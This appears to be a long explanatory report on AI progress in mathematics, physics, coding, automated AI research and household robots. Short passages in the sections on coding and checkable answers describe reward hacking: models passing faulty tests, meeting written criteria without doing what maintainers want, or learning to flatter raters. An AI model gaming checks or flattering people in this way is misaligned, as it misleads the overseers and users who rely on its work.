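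Somebody would also have to supply 30,000 well-posed problems every day, and Chandra and colleagues needed about thirty contributors to collect 50. The copies would have the same blind spots, so if one fails at a problem because it lacks the right idea, the other 9,999 may well fail too.

A case from October shows this limit. Two Microsoft researchers, Zhao Song and Xinzhi Zhang, proved the KLS conjecture, a 1995 question about how best to cut high-dimensional shapes in two. Their AI agents helped explore more than 100 approaches. But the researchers found the crucial step themselves, and agents working alone with a similar amount of computing failed, according to iXBT's *ИИ помог доказать 31-летнюю математическую гипотезу многомерной геометрии* (2026).

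A better model can help with a problem when running more copies of an older one doesn't. IO+'s *How a mathematician watched AI grow from servant to grandmaster* (2026) reports that Tom Verhoeff, a retired mathematician, had worked with AI on a 150-page proof of a conjecture from 1965. In March he asked a model to solve the problem from scratch and got nothing useful. In September the newer Claude Opus 5.5 took a few hours to find the core of a different proof, which was under 30 pages long.

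### Imitating people and learning from results

A model that learns only to predict human text does best by writing what a person would probably write, including the mistakes. But a machine that imitates several people can still be more accurate than any one of them. If three doctors make independent diagnoses and each is right 70% of the time, a machine that copies the majority is right 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). However, it will never suggest a diagnosis that none of the three would consider.

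Learning from checked results removes that restriction. Snowflake's *Arctic-SWE* explains how this works for programming. An agent reads a bug report, explores the code, edits it and runs tests. Training rewards the agent if the fix works, even if it looks nothing like what a programmer would write. Snowflake's version of this training raised a small model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, from 47.4% to 62.0%.

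The method needs occasional successes, because there is nothing to reward if every attempt fails. It also needs a reliable way to check the results. Snowflake found that nearly a third of the training tasks it audited had tests that would accept a wrong fix, and that removing those tasks or strengthening their tests produced better models.

The best-known early demonstration came from the board game Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. DeepMind had first trained it to predict strong players' moves, then had it improve by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with the rules and no human games. After three days of playing itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

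DeepMind's 2017 paper, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, also describes a comparable network that learned from human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught one but played worse. In Go, at least, imitating the best humans more closely did not lead to stronger play.

Go suits this kind of training unusually well, however. The rules determine who won, and a computer can play millions of games cheaply.

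### What the 2026 proofs show

Computers can now check mathematical proofs, much as they can use the rules of Go to check who won a game. The proofs are written in Lean, a programming language precise enough for a computer to check every step. Three results from the last weeks of 2026 have Lean proofs, but they are evidence of somewhat different abilities.

According to the Riemann hypothesis, certain zeros of the "zeta function" all lie on one line, which limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof on November 20 after about six weeks of work with Claude, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines long. A day later, two groups of Lean specialists declared "full confidence" in it, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

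Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge says he steered the work toward combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line." He does not yet understand all the arguments. The proof shows that a mathematician and an AI together can do what nobody had managed in 167 years, but not how far Claude would have got alone.

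It is also unclear how original the proof is. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between fields. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to tell whether it contains either.

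The polynomial Hirsch conjecture concerns shapes with flat sides. On a cube, a trip along the edges from one corner to the opposite one takes three steps. The conjecture held that, in any number of dimensions, the longest such trip grows no faster than some polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. On November 24, OpenAI released a disproof produced by AI. Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the result "remarkably strong" but of limited practical relevance. The smallest shape it constructs apparently has 10^(10^19) dimensions, a number with about ten billion billion digits.

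No computer could have found a shape of that size by trying shapes one at a time. In July, Alpöge had posted a counterexample, found with Anthropic's model Fable, to another old problem, the Jacobian conjecture. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* reports that the mathematician Andrew Blumberg was unimpressed, since machines can easily check many formulas. His criticism doesn't apply to the Hirsch disproof, which required a general argument.

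The invariant subspace problem is about operators, rules that move every point of a space in a regular way. Mathematicians had long asked whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space, a kind of infinite-dimensional space, must map some smaller part of that space into itself. In December Anthropic published an operator that maps no such part into itself. Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) explains that the construction links larger and larger finite spaces, with small adjustments, until they approach an infinite one.

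*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) independently rebuilt the proof, which passed three different proof checkers. The audit also confirmed that the proof concerns Hilbert spaces, not the broader class of Banach spaces, for which counterexamples already existed. Anthropic credits the result to an internal Claude model and says its researchers read and confirmed the paper and improved its presentation. The result is therefore better evidence than the Riemann proof of what AI can do by itself.

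Together these results are strong evidence that AI can outperform the best humans at finding proofs, but weaker evidence about the rest of mathematics. In November, an OpenAI model's paper on multiplying tables of numbers mentioned a second result in its summary, about checking whether a list contains duplicates. One expert thinks this result may matter more than everything OpenAI's AI had solved before. Outside researchers noticed this, not OpenAI, according to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026). AI also leaves many problems unsolved. By Mowshowitz's account, OpenAI's big October release covered 90 of the top 500 open problems, with an average of about three hours of computing per question.

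### Better than the answer key

The physics test by Chandra and colleagues covers a wider range of subjects, from fluid flow to black holes, and no physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the problems. Astra solved 46 of the 50 even without web access, which suggests it had memorized much of the research literature.

Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they checked with the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and Astra was right in every case. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) also found faulty grading in leading physics benchmarks when experts marked the answers again. An answer key can't measure how good an AI is once the AI makes fewer mistakes than the people who write the key.

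Still, these calculations needed known techniques, often adapted from a recent paper, and the test graded only the final answer. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, warns that a correct number doesn't prove the argument behind it is valid. Some contributors had also used AI to work out their own solutions.

Chandra and colleagues found agents much less impressive at the earlier stages of research. In their experience, agents asked to propose new problems dwell on details that physicists find uninteresting. Agents are also poor at switching from a problem that proves too hard to a simpler one that is still worth solving. The test shows that AI has matched or passed world experts at calculation, which is only one part of a physicist's job.

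### Code that works and code that people want

A tester can judge code by running it or by asking whether an experienced programmer would accept it, and AI does much better by the first standard. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* used 65 changes from the company's own software as tasks and graded agents with hidden tests. The best agent solved 62 at least once in three attempts.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) uses the second standard, grading whether a project's maintainers, who decide what goes into the code, would accept a change. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task in the original version, according to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). A change that fails any essential requirement scores zero. Changes that meet them all earn points for qualities such as good style and staying within the request.

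In October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. The best score in November was 49.1%, for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). At least 49.1% of its changes must have met the essential requirements. Maintainers may reject fewer than the remaining 50.9%, because an acceptable change can still lose points.

A test by researchers from Alibaba and several Asian universities found a similar gap between getting most of a task right and completing it, the news site Arab48 reported in November. Astra met 69.9% of the criteria on average but met all of them on only 26.4% of the 273 tasks. The researchers chose requests that had given users trouble with earlier AI tools, so Astra would probably do better on ordinary requests.

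These results can't show exactly how far AI is behind human programmers, because there are no human scores under the same rules. But they make it hard to argue that AI has passed the best programmers the way it has passed the best Go players.

### Does AI pass people only where a machine can check the answer?

AI has done best in areas where a computer can check the answers, such as Go, formal proofs and numerical physics. It may pass people only in such areas. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models will solve the toughest math problems but struggle to plan a wedding. If so, the third premise covers only part of intellectual work.

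One reply is that the part that can be checked is very large. The AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test," including some of the work of improving AI. Developers can also make more work testable. FrontierCode turned maintainers' preferences into written criteria, and a developer could train models on similar lists. The danger is that a model learns to meet the listed criteria without doing what the maintainers want, much as Snowflake's faulty tests would have rewarded wrong fixes.

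Another reply is that people don't have reliable checks in these areas either. A wedding planner might learn from twenty weddings a year, and some of the feedback is just politeness. Ten thousand copies of an AI planner could each plan a wedding in a single season, and developers could use the feedback to train the next version. That might be enough for it to pass the best human planner, even if each couple's rating is unreliable. But if couples give higher ratings to planners who flatter them, training on more ratings will only make the AI better at flattery.

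Skills learned on tasks with checkable answers may also carry over to other work, though the evidence is mixed. In the MIT study, AI improved on ordinary work tasks that people graded by judgment, but METR found it worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

For now, the objection seems right about where AI has clearly passed the best humans. It is less convincing as a prediction that AI will stop at human level elsewhere, because it gives a reason for progress to be slower there, not a reason for it to stop. Even an AI that only equaled a good wedding planner could work for thousands of couples at once.

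### Limits that intelligence can't remove

Some tasks leave no room for improvement. A careful adult can already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so the most intelligent machine imaginable could only draw.

Other tasks depend on chaotic systems, which magnify small errors. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. An initial error of 0.1°C would grow to 10°C in about 13 days, making the forecast useless. Measurements ten times as accurate would extend the forecast by less than a week. A more intelligent forecaster could design better instruments and models, but each extra week would require another improvement of that size.

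Missing data limits any reasoner. If 60 out of 100 patients recover after taking a drug, the true recovery rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. Thinking harder about those 100 patients won't narrow the range much, so somebody has to treat more patients and wait for the results. Missing information was also part of the difficulty in the one physics problem that Astra failed. The problem asked for an equation that would produce a given curve, and the person who set it had information that the agents didn't.

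These limits apply to people too, so they restrict how far ahead a machine can get but don't prevent it from getting ahead. A machine can't interpret a patient's test results better than a doctor who draws every possible conclusion from them. But few doctors manage that every time, and the machine might also be better at choosing which test to order next.

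## Could AI speed up its own development?

AI already helps its developers build better AI, and at Anthropic it has probably sped up progress a good deal. It is much less certain that each improvement will make the next come sooner, which is what an intelligence explosion requires. For that to happen, AI only has to be good at AI research. It could still be unable to teach a class or sell a house, and so fall short of the usual definitions of AGI.

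### Good's argument and the modern version

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design even better ones. Good wrote that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion."

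The argument gives a reason to expect continued improvement, but not necessarily faster improvement. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that an explosion doesn't have to follow if new ideas get harder to find, or if the process depends on something that machines can't speed up. If each new design is 10% better than the last but takes twice as long to find, the machines keep improving, but more and more slowly.

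The modern version of Good's argument starts with a less capable machine. AI takes over a growing share of AI research, which includes writing code, running experiments and deciding which experiments to run next. The better it gets at this work, the faster its successors arrive. Some people call any such help "recursive self-improvement," while others reserve the term for AI that builds its successor alone, so people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether it has begun.

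### When does the feedback speed up?

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = k × R^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is the level of the software. If A doubles, a developer can train an equally capable model with half the computing power.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- R is research effort, whether from people or from AI.
- λ (lambda) is how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort brings twice the progress. If λ is 0.5, twice the effort brings only 41% more, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work.
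- β (beta) is how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same effort produces half the percentage growth once A has doubled.
- k is a constant that sets the overall pace.

If people do all the research and their number doesn't change, growth slows whenever β is above 0. Now suppose AI does all of it. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can do twice as much research, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

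growth rate = k × A^(λ−β)

This rises with A only if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β. If r is 1, growth continues at a steady percentage rate, and if r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

The table shows how much this matters when β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months. Each doubling then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

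| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6 months | 5.2 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.4 | About 23 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 30 months |
| 0.8 | 6 months | 6.9 | 7.9 | 9.1 | 10.4 | About 40 months |

The three cases look similar for the first year, so they would be hard to tell apart from early data. By the fifth doubling, the slowest case takes three times as long as the fastest. If r stayed at 1.2, efficiency would double infinitely many times in about 46 months. No real software could improve that much, so r would have to fall. But even the slowest case makes software 32 times as efficient in under three and a half years, a very large change without any explosion.

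This version of the model holds the amount of computing hardware fixed. In practice, companies can also spend revenue from better AI on more chips, and AI might eventually run the robots that build them. These slower feedback loops would add to the fast one in the model.

### How large is r?

The published estimates of r come from years when people did nearly all the research. No company exists where AI does all the research, so nobody has measured r under those conditions.

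Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organization, used a central estimate of about 1.2 for r in 2025, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI put r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for computer vision, with wide margins of error. Stockfish is convenient to study because programmers can play each version against the last, but improving a chess program may not be much like improving a language model.

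Cunningham and colleagues estimate that r is about 1. During steady growth, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, and they estimate that both efficiency and effort have roughly tripled each year. Other estimates of software progress range from 2.5-fold a year, for one stage of training at the largest scale, to tenfold for the whole process. If effort still triples, r is 0.8 at the low end (ln 2.5 / ln 3) and 2.1 at the high end (ln 10 / ln 3). With an r of 2.1, all five doublings in the example above would take 11 months in total. The available data therefore don't show whether automated research would speed up or slow down.

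The model also assumes that research effort rises in proportion to improvements in the software, which isn't true while people still do much of the work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore calculated the present case separately. They measured AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They estimate that progress would keep accelerating on its own if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. In the simple model's terms, a 1% improvement in software adds only about 0.6% to research effort.

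By those numbers, AI speeds up research, but not enough to cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough and think the gain per point has been rising. They published it in September 2026, before the most detailed evidence from inside an AI company came out.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, worked with Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It saw test scores for unreleased models and records of computing power, and interviewed about 15 employees. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes much of the resulting report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

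METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier because it includes the newest unreleased models.

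The cause of the speed-up is harder to identify. METR was confident that it was not faster growth in training compute. It attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, but thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A new technique like this can speed up progress even if people do all the research.

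The employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal Slack polls, they said the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally fast. Suppose AI makes 55% of the work on a project 12 times faster and doesn't speed up the rest. A project that used to take 100 days now takes about 50 (55/12 + 45), so the company works only about twice as fast.

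METR listed several reasons why its estimate could be wrong. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI tends to improve fastest, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. Anthropic's redactions also make the reasoning hard to check. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted this, but said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

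In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR compared that report with a private version and other internal data and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR doesn't accept payment for such work, but AI companies give it free use of their models.

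AI could double the pace of progress once without starting an acceleration that sustains itself. If it cuts the time needed to double software efficiency from six months to three and the time then stays at three, progress is faster but there is no explosion. Some of the speed-up might also come from changes that a company can't repeat for long. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute that went to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Because the share can't exceed 100%, it can grow 100-fold again only if it was 0.01% or less before those six months.

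METR still saw a significant risk that progress would accelerate further. It found no sign that algorithms, data or computing power would stop progress within 12 months, but its view of these limits changed several times during the assessment, and it wasn't confident in the conclusion.

### How much of the research does AI do?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular public reports on how much of the company's research AI performs. Its index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads," completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

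Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did roughly another two-thirds of the work under close direction, which put more than 90% of the total at AL3 or above. None of it reached AL5. About 30,000 AI agents ran at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

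The rise from 1% to 26% in six months is striking, but the index has weaknesses. Anthropic built it from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky. The index also doesn't measure speed. If Claude leads a task that a person would have finished in the same time, the index goes up but research gets no faster.

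The amount of code written is also an imperfect measure of AI's effect on productivity. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company adopted in May 2026, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The amount of code alone can't distinguish between two explanations that METR (2026) considered for such an increase. AI might have made coding at least 23 times faster while the extra code was worth little, or the speed-up might have been smaller and the extra code more valuable.

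Estimates from outside Anthropic have mostly been lower than its employees'. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers, possibly because they knew that people tend to overestimate these gains. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from earlier in 2026, gave a speed-up of about 1.6 times for research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic.

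### Can AI choose the right experiments?

AI is extremely good at reaching a research goal that somebody else has set. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the code run faster without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that these figures are not speed-ups in real training, since the result depends on how inefficient the starting code is.

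Models' ability to decide what to try is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction, then asked models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But on another 127 moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Models with these results might be useful for catching mistakes without being ready to lead the research.

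Anthropic had Claude agents study how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The agents designed every experiment themselves. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the lowest and highest expected scores in a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

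### What could hold the process back?

The most discussed obstacle is computing power, which AI researchers need to test ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to the final training of its products, and the rest went to experiments. If a company replaced 1,000 human researchers with a million AI researchers but had the same number of chips, most of the new researchers would be waiting to run their experiments.

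How much limited computing power would slow AI's self-improvement depends on how easily thinking can substitute for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Researchers and computing power could replace each other fairly well in one version of their analysis, but not in the version that accounted for the growing size of the experiments that matter. The first result would permit a rapid intelligence explosion on existing chips, while the second would make one much less likely, so the study is inconclusive.

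The usual reply is that better researchers waste less computing power. They can choose more informative experiments, test ideas on smaller models and write faster code. If AI chose experiments twice as efficiently as people do, it would be like having twice as many chips for that work. But some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, and a company can only find that out by training a large one.

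A second objection is that ideas get harder to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, companies have needed more and more research effort to keep growth steady. The model accounts for this through β, and estimates of r do too, so an estimate above 1 already includes the effect. The objection is still a good reason to expect r to fall eventually, as researchers use up the easier improvements. For instance, software that uses chips at half their capacity can at most double its efficiency by using them more fully.

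Some parts of the work may also be hard to automate. Suppose training a model costs $100 million, split equally between two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process free, the total falls to $50 million and stays there. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt." Anthropic already has a version of this problem, because Claude writes code faster than people can review it.

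Anthropic replies that flashes of genius are rare in AI research and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. If people only had to set directions, a small part of the work, each person could steer far more research. That seems right, but it isn't enough to produce an intelligence explosion. If people's part takes up 5% of the original time and AI can't speed it up, research can become at most 20 times faster, however good the AI gets. To get past that limit, AI would have to choose the directions too.

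Delays also limit how fast AI could speed up its own development, even when r is well above 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes in its model the time between an improvement in AI and the faster research that results. If a company takes three months to train and test a new model, a discovery made today can't produce a better AI researcher before then. Some discoveries, such as a way to run existing models more cheaply, speed up research sooner.

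An acceleration could also be limited to certain kinds of work. AI might keep getting better at optimizing code, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, but improve much more slowly at nursing or running a business. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a serious possibility. AI could then speed up its own development without soon outperforming people at nearly every task.

Two METR researchers who co-wrote the paper said in July that they did not find the evidence for any of these obstacles overwhelming and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration (METR 2026). Their reading is fair, because each obstacle is plausible but nobody has shown that any of them would stop the process before AI became far more capable than it is now.

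### What researchers and forecasters expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* reports 25 interviews with researchers from August and September 2025. Only two of the researchers clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, and 20 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews, and data in five. Fifteen researchers distinguished running experiments from coming up with ideas, and they often expected the ideas to be harder for AI.

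Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers had seen progress firsthand, and one said that past arguments for a slowdown had "just turned out to be false." Skeptics replied that the companies want to impress investors. Academics also have professional reasons for doubt. One said that a colleague who talks about an intelligence explosion risks looking like "a bit of a crackpot."

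These numbers may not represent the views of AI researchers in general. The interviewers invited 182 people, and 10 of the 25 who took part came through personal connections or recommendations. The interviews also took place before Anthropic's models got better at suggesting the next step in a research session, so some of the researchers might now see choosing experiments as less of an obstacle. That improvement is weaker evidence about whether AI can come up with an entirely new approach, which one doctoral student considered beyond the models of the time.

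In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) considered it plausible that progress before 2030 would slow down, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically. In the report's pilot study, the median probability given to a threefold speed-up was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. They answered before METR's assessment, which put a speed-up of that size at Anthropic at the upper end of the plausible range. METR used a different baseline period, and one company's progress on well-specified tasks is much narrower than progress across the field. Even so, forecasters would probably give higher numbers if asked the same question today.

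## How close are robots to human physical ability?

Robots already match people at a few physical jobs, such as picking items in a warehouse designed for robots. A leading humanoid tested in ordinary homes in September 2026 worked slowly and finished simple chores a little more than half the time. No robot has come close to doing the range of manual work that an ordinary adult can do.

### Why hands are harder than theorems

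In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make a computer play checkers as well as an adult, but very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, because animals have been getting better at seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. Walking across a room is a hard problem that feels easy to people because their brains are extremely good at it.

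The paradox applies more to some kinds of movement than others, and most of what remains difficult involves hands. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) found that robots were already delivering food, carrying goods around warehouses and inspecting equipment underwater. A robot crossing a room can be off by 10 centimeters, but the same error would make it miss a glass it was reaching for.

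Robot hands are also hard to train. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but hardly anyone has recorded the forces and finger movements involved in buttoning a shirt. Recovering from mistakes takes longer too. An AI can try again as soon as a checker rejects its faulty proof, but when a robot drops a glass, somebody has to clean up before the next attempt, so a developer can't run millions of attempts overnight as DeepMind did with Go.

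### How small errors add up

If a robot succeeds at each step with probability p, and one failure ruins the job, its chance of finishing a job with n steps is:

chance of finishing = pⁿ

A robot that succeeds at 99% of steps finishes a 100-step job only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 95% per step it almost never finishes, and at 99.9% it finishes about 90% of the time.

Recovering from mistakes makes a robot much more reliable. Suppose a robot that succeeds at 99% of steps notices nine out of ten of its failures and tries those steps once more. Its failure rate per step drops from 1% to about 0.11%, and it finishes the job about 90% of the time. But a second try is only possible if the first did no lasting damage, such as burning an omelet.

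### From a camera image to a movement

Most of the leading robots use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. It works in a loop:

1. Cameras photograph the scene, and sensors measure the position of the robot's joints.
2. A large network, usually one that developers first trained on images and text, combines this information with an instruction such as "put the towel in the basket."
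3. A smaller network produces a short sequence of motor commands, often about a second's worth.
4. The robot carries out some or all of the commands, takes new pictures and starts again.

The two networks can run at different speeds. *Helix*, from the American humanoid maker Figure, describes an early model in which the larger network works out the goal while the smaller one adjusts the movements 200 times a second. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a later version that also uses palm cameras and fingertip touch sensors, and controls every joint from the legs to the fingers.

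Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco startup, released a robot model called π0.7 in April 2026. It combines an open Google language model, which has four billion adjustable numbers, with a smaller part that generates movements and has 860 million, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. While the robot works, another model draws pictures of what the next stage should look like, such as a shirt with one sleeve folded in.

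### Four ways to teach a robot

Robot training usually starts with demonstrations. A person steers the robot by remote control through the same short task, often hundreds of times, and the robot's neural network learns to copy the movements. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) reports that the company's partners followed much the same process whatever the task. They collected demonstrations, trained a model, tested it, and used the failures to decide what to demonstrate next. After four days of this, one partner had a robot smoothing the rough edges of parts for its own assembly.

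Video of people is cheaper to collect because it doesn't tie up a robot. Figure gathers it through a phone app and wearable cameras for a dataset called Index. Леви reports in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* that more than 86,000 people contribute each week, adding about 35 minutes of video every second. However, video doesn't show how hard a hand squeezed, only where it went.

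Simulation works well for training robots to walk. Figure trained Helix 02's balance in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once, varying the conditions so that the skill would carry over to real robots. Simulation works much less well for handling objects, where friction and tiny changes of shape matter. An error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass of water.

Robots can also improve through practice. In Physical Intelligence's Recap method, a robot learns first from demonstrations, then from human corrections while it works, and finally by practicing alone and assessing its results. TecnoAndroid's *Robot, la nuova era domestica* reports that the method more than doubled performance in Physical Intelligence's internal tests.

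### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure ran the most informative household test of 2026. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. Its robots did three chores there using a new model, Helix 2.5. The rules below come from Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), and the success rates come from the Taiwanese news site NOWnews.

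| Chore | What counted as success | Time limit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | Pillows and both duvet corners in the top third of the bed, duvet smooth | One minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 67% |
| Folding towels | All four corners of each towel within about an inch of one another | Three minutes per towel | 62% |
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | One minute per toy | 40% |

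Overall, the robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. Trials earned no partial credit and counted as failures if a person had to step in for safety. Figure fixed the scoring rules in advance and had the trials scored blind. For each chore, it used the same version of the model in all 30 homes, and it checked that the toys, towels and bedding had not appeared in the training data for these chores.

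The 40% success rate for tidying implies a much higher success rate per toy. If a robot has to pick up 14 toys and its failures are independent, a 40% chance of getting them all means that it succeeds with about 94% of individual toys (0.4^(1/14)). It would need to succeed with about 99.3% of them to tidy nine rooms out of ten.

Figure also tested an otherwise identical model that had not trained on Index, and it succeeded in only 9% of trials (Леви gives 8.3%). This is good evidence that robots learn something useful from human video. Progress also appears to be quick. According to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), Helix 2.5 needed half as much task-specific data as Helix 02 and did as well in unfamiliar homes as Helix 02 had done in a single familiar place.

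The homes and objects were new, but Figure had trained the model on all three chores in other places, so the test doesn't show how a robot would handle a chore it hadn't been trained on, such as cleaning an oven. Figure also ran the test itself. The robots were slow. In one video, folding four towels took more than five minutes, 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) reported. Most people could do it in about one. Figure cautions that it has not solved general humanoid robotics, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

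### Where robots do better

Robots succeed more often at narrower jobs. The results below come from Rivière and Denain's February 2026 review, and many are the companies' own figures.

| Robot | Task | Success rate | Speed | New places or objects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Vulcan | Picking and storing warehouse items | Over 99%, by roboticists' estimates | Close to human | Wide range of items, fixed surroundings |
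| Humanoids at CATL, a Chinese battery maker | Plugging connectors into battery packs | 99% | Human | Not shown |
| DYNA Robotics | Folding napkins for 24 hours | 99.4% | 60% of human | Has folded in several new places |
| Figure | Sorting packages for an hour | 95% | A quarter of human | Not shown |
| Physical Intelligence | Folding T-shirts and shorts | 95% (75% for harder items such as jeans) | About a fifth of human on simple items | A later model folded 50 new items in a new home |
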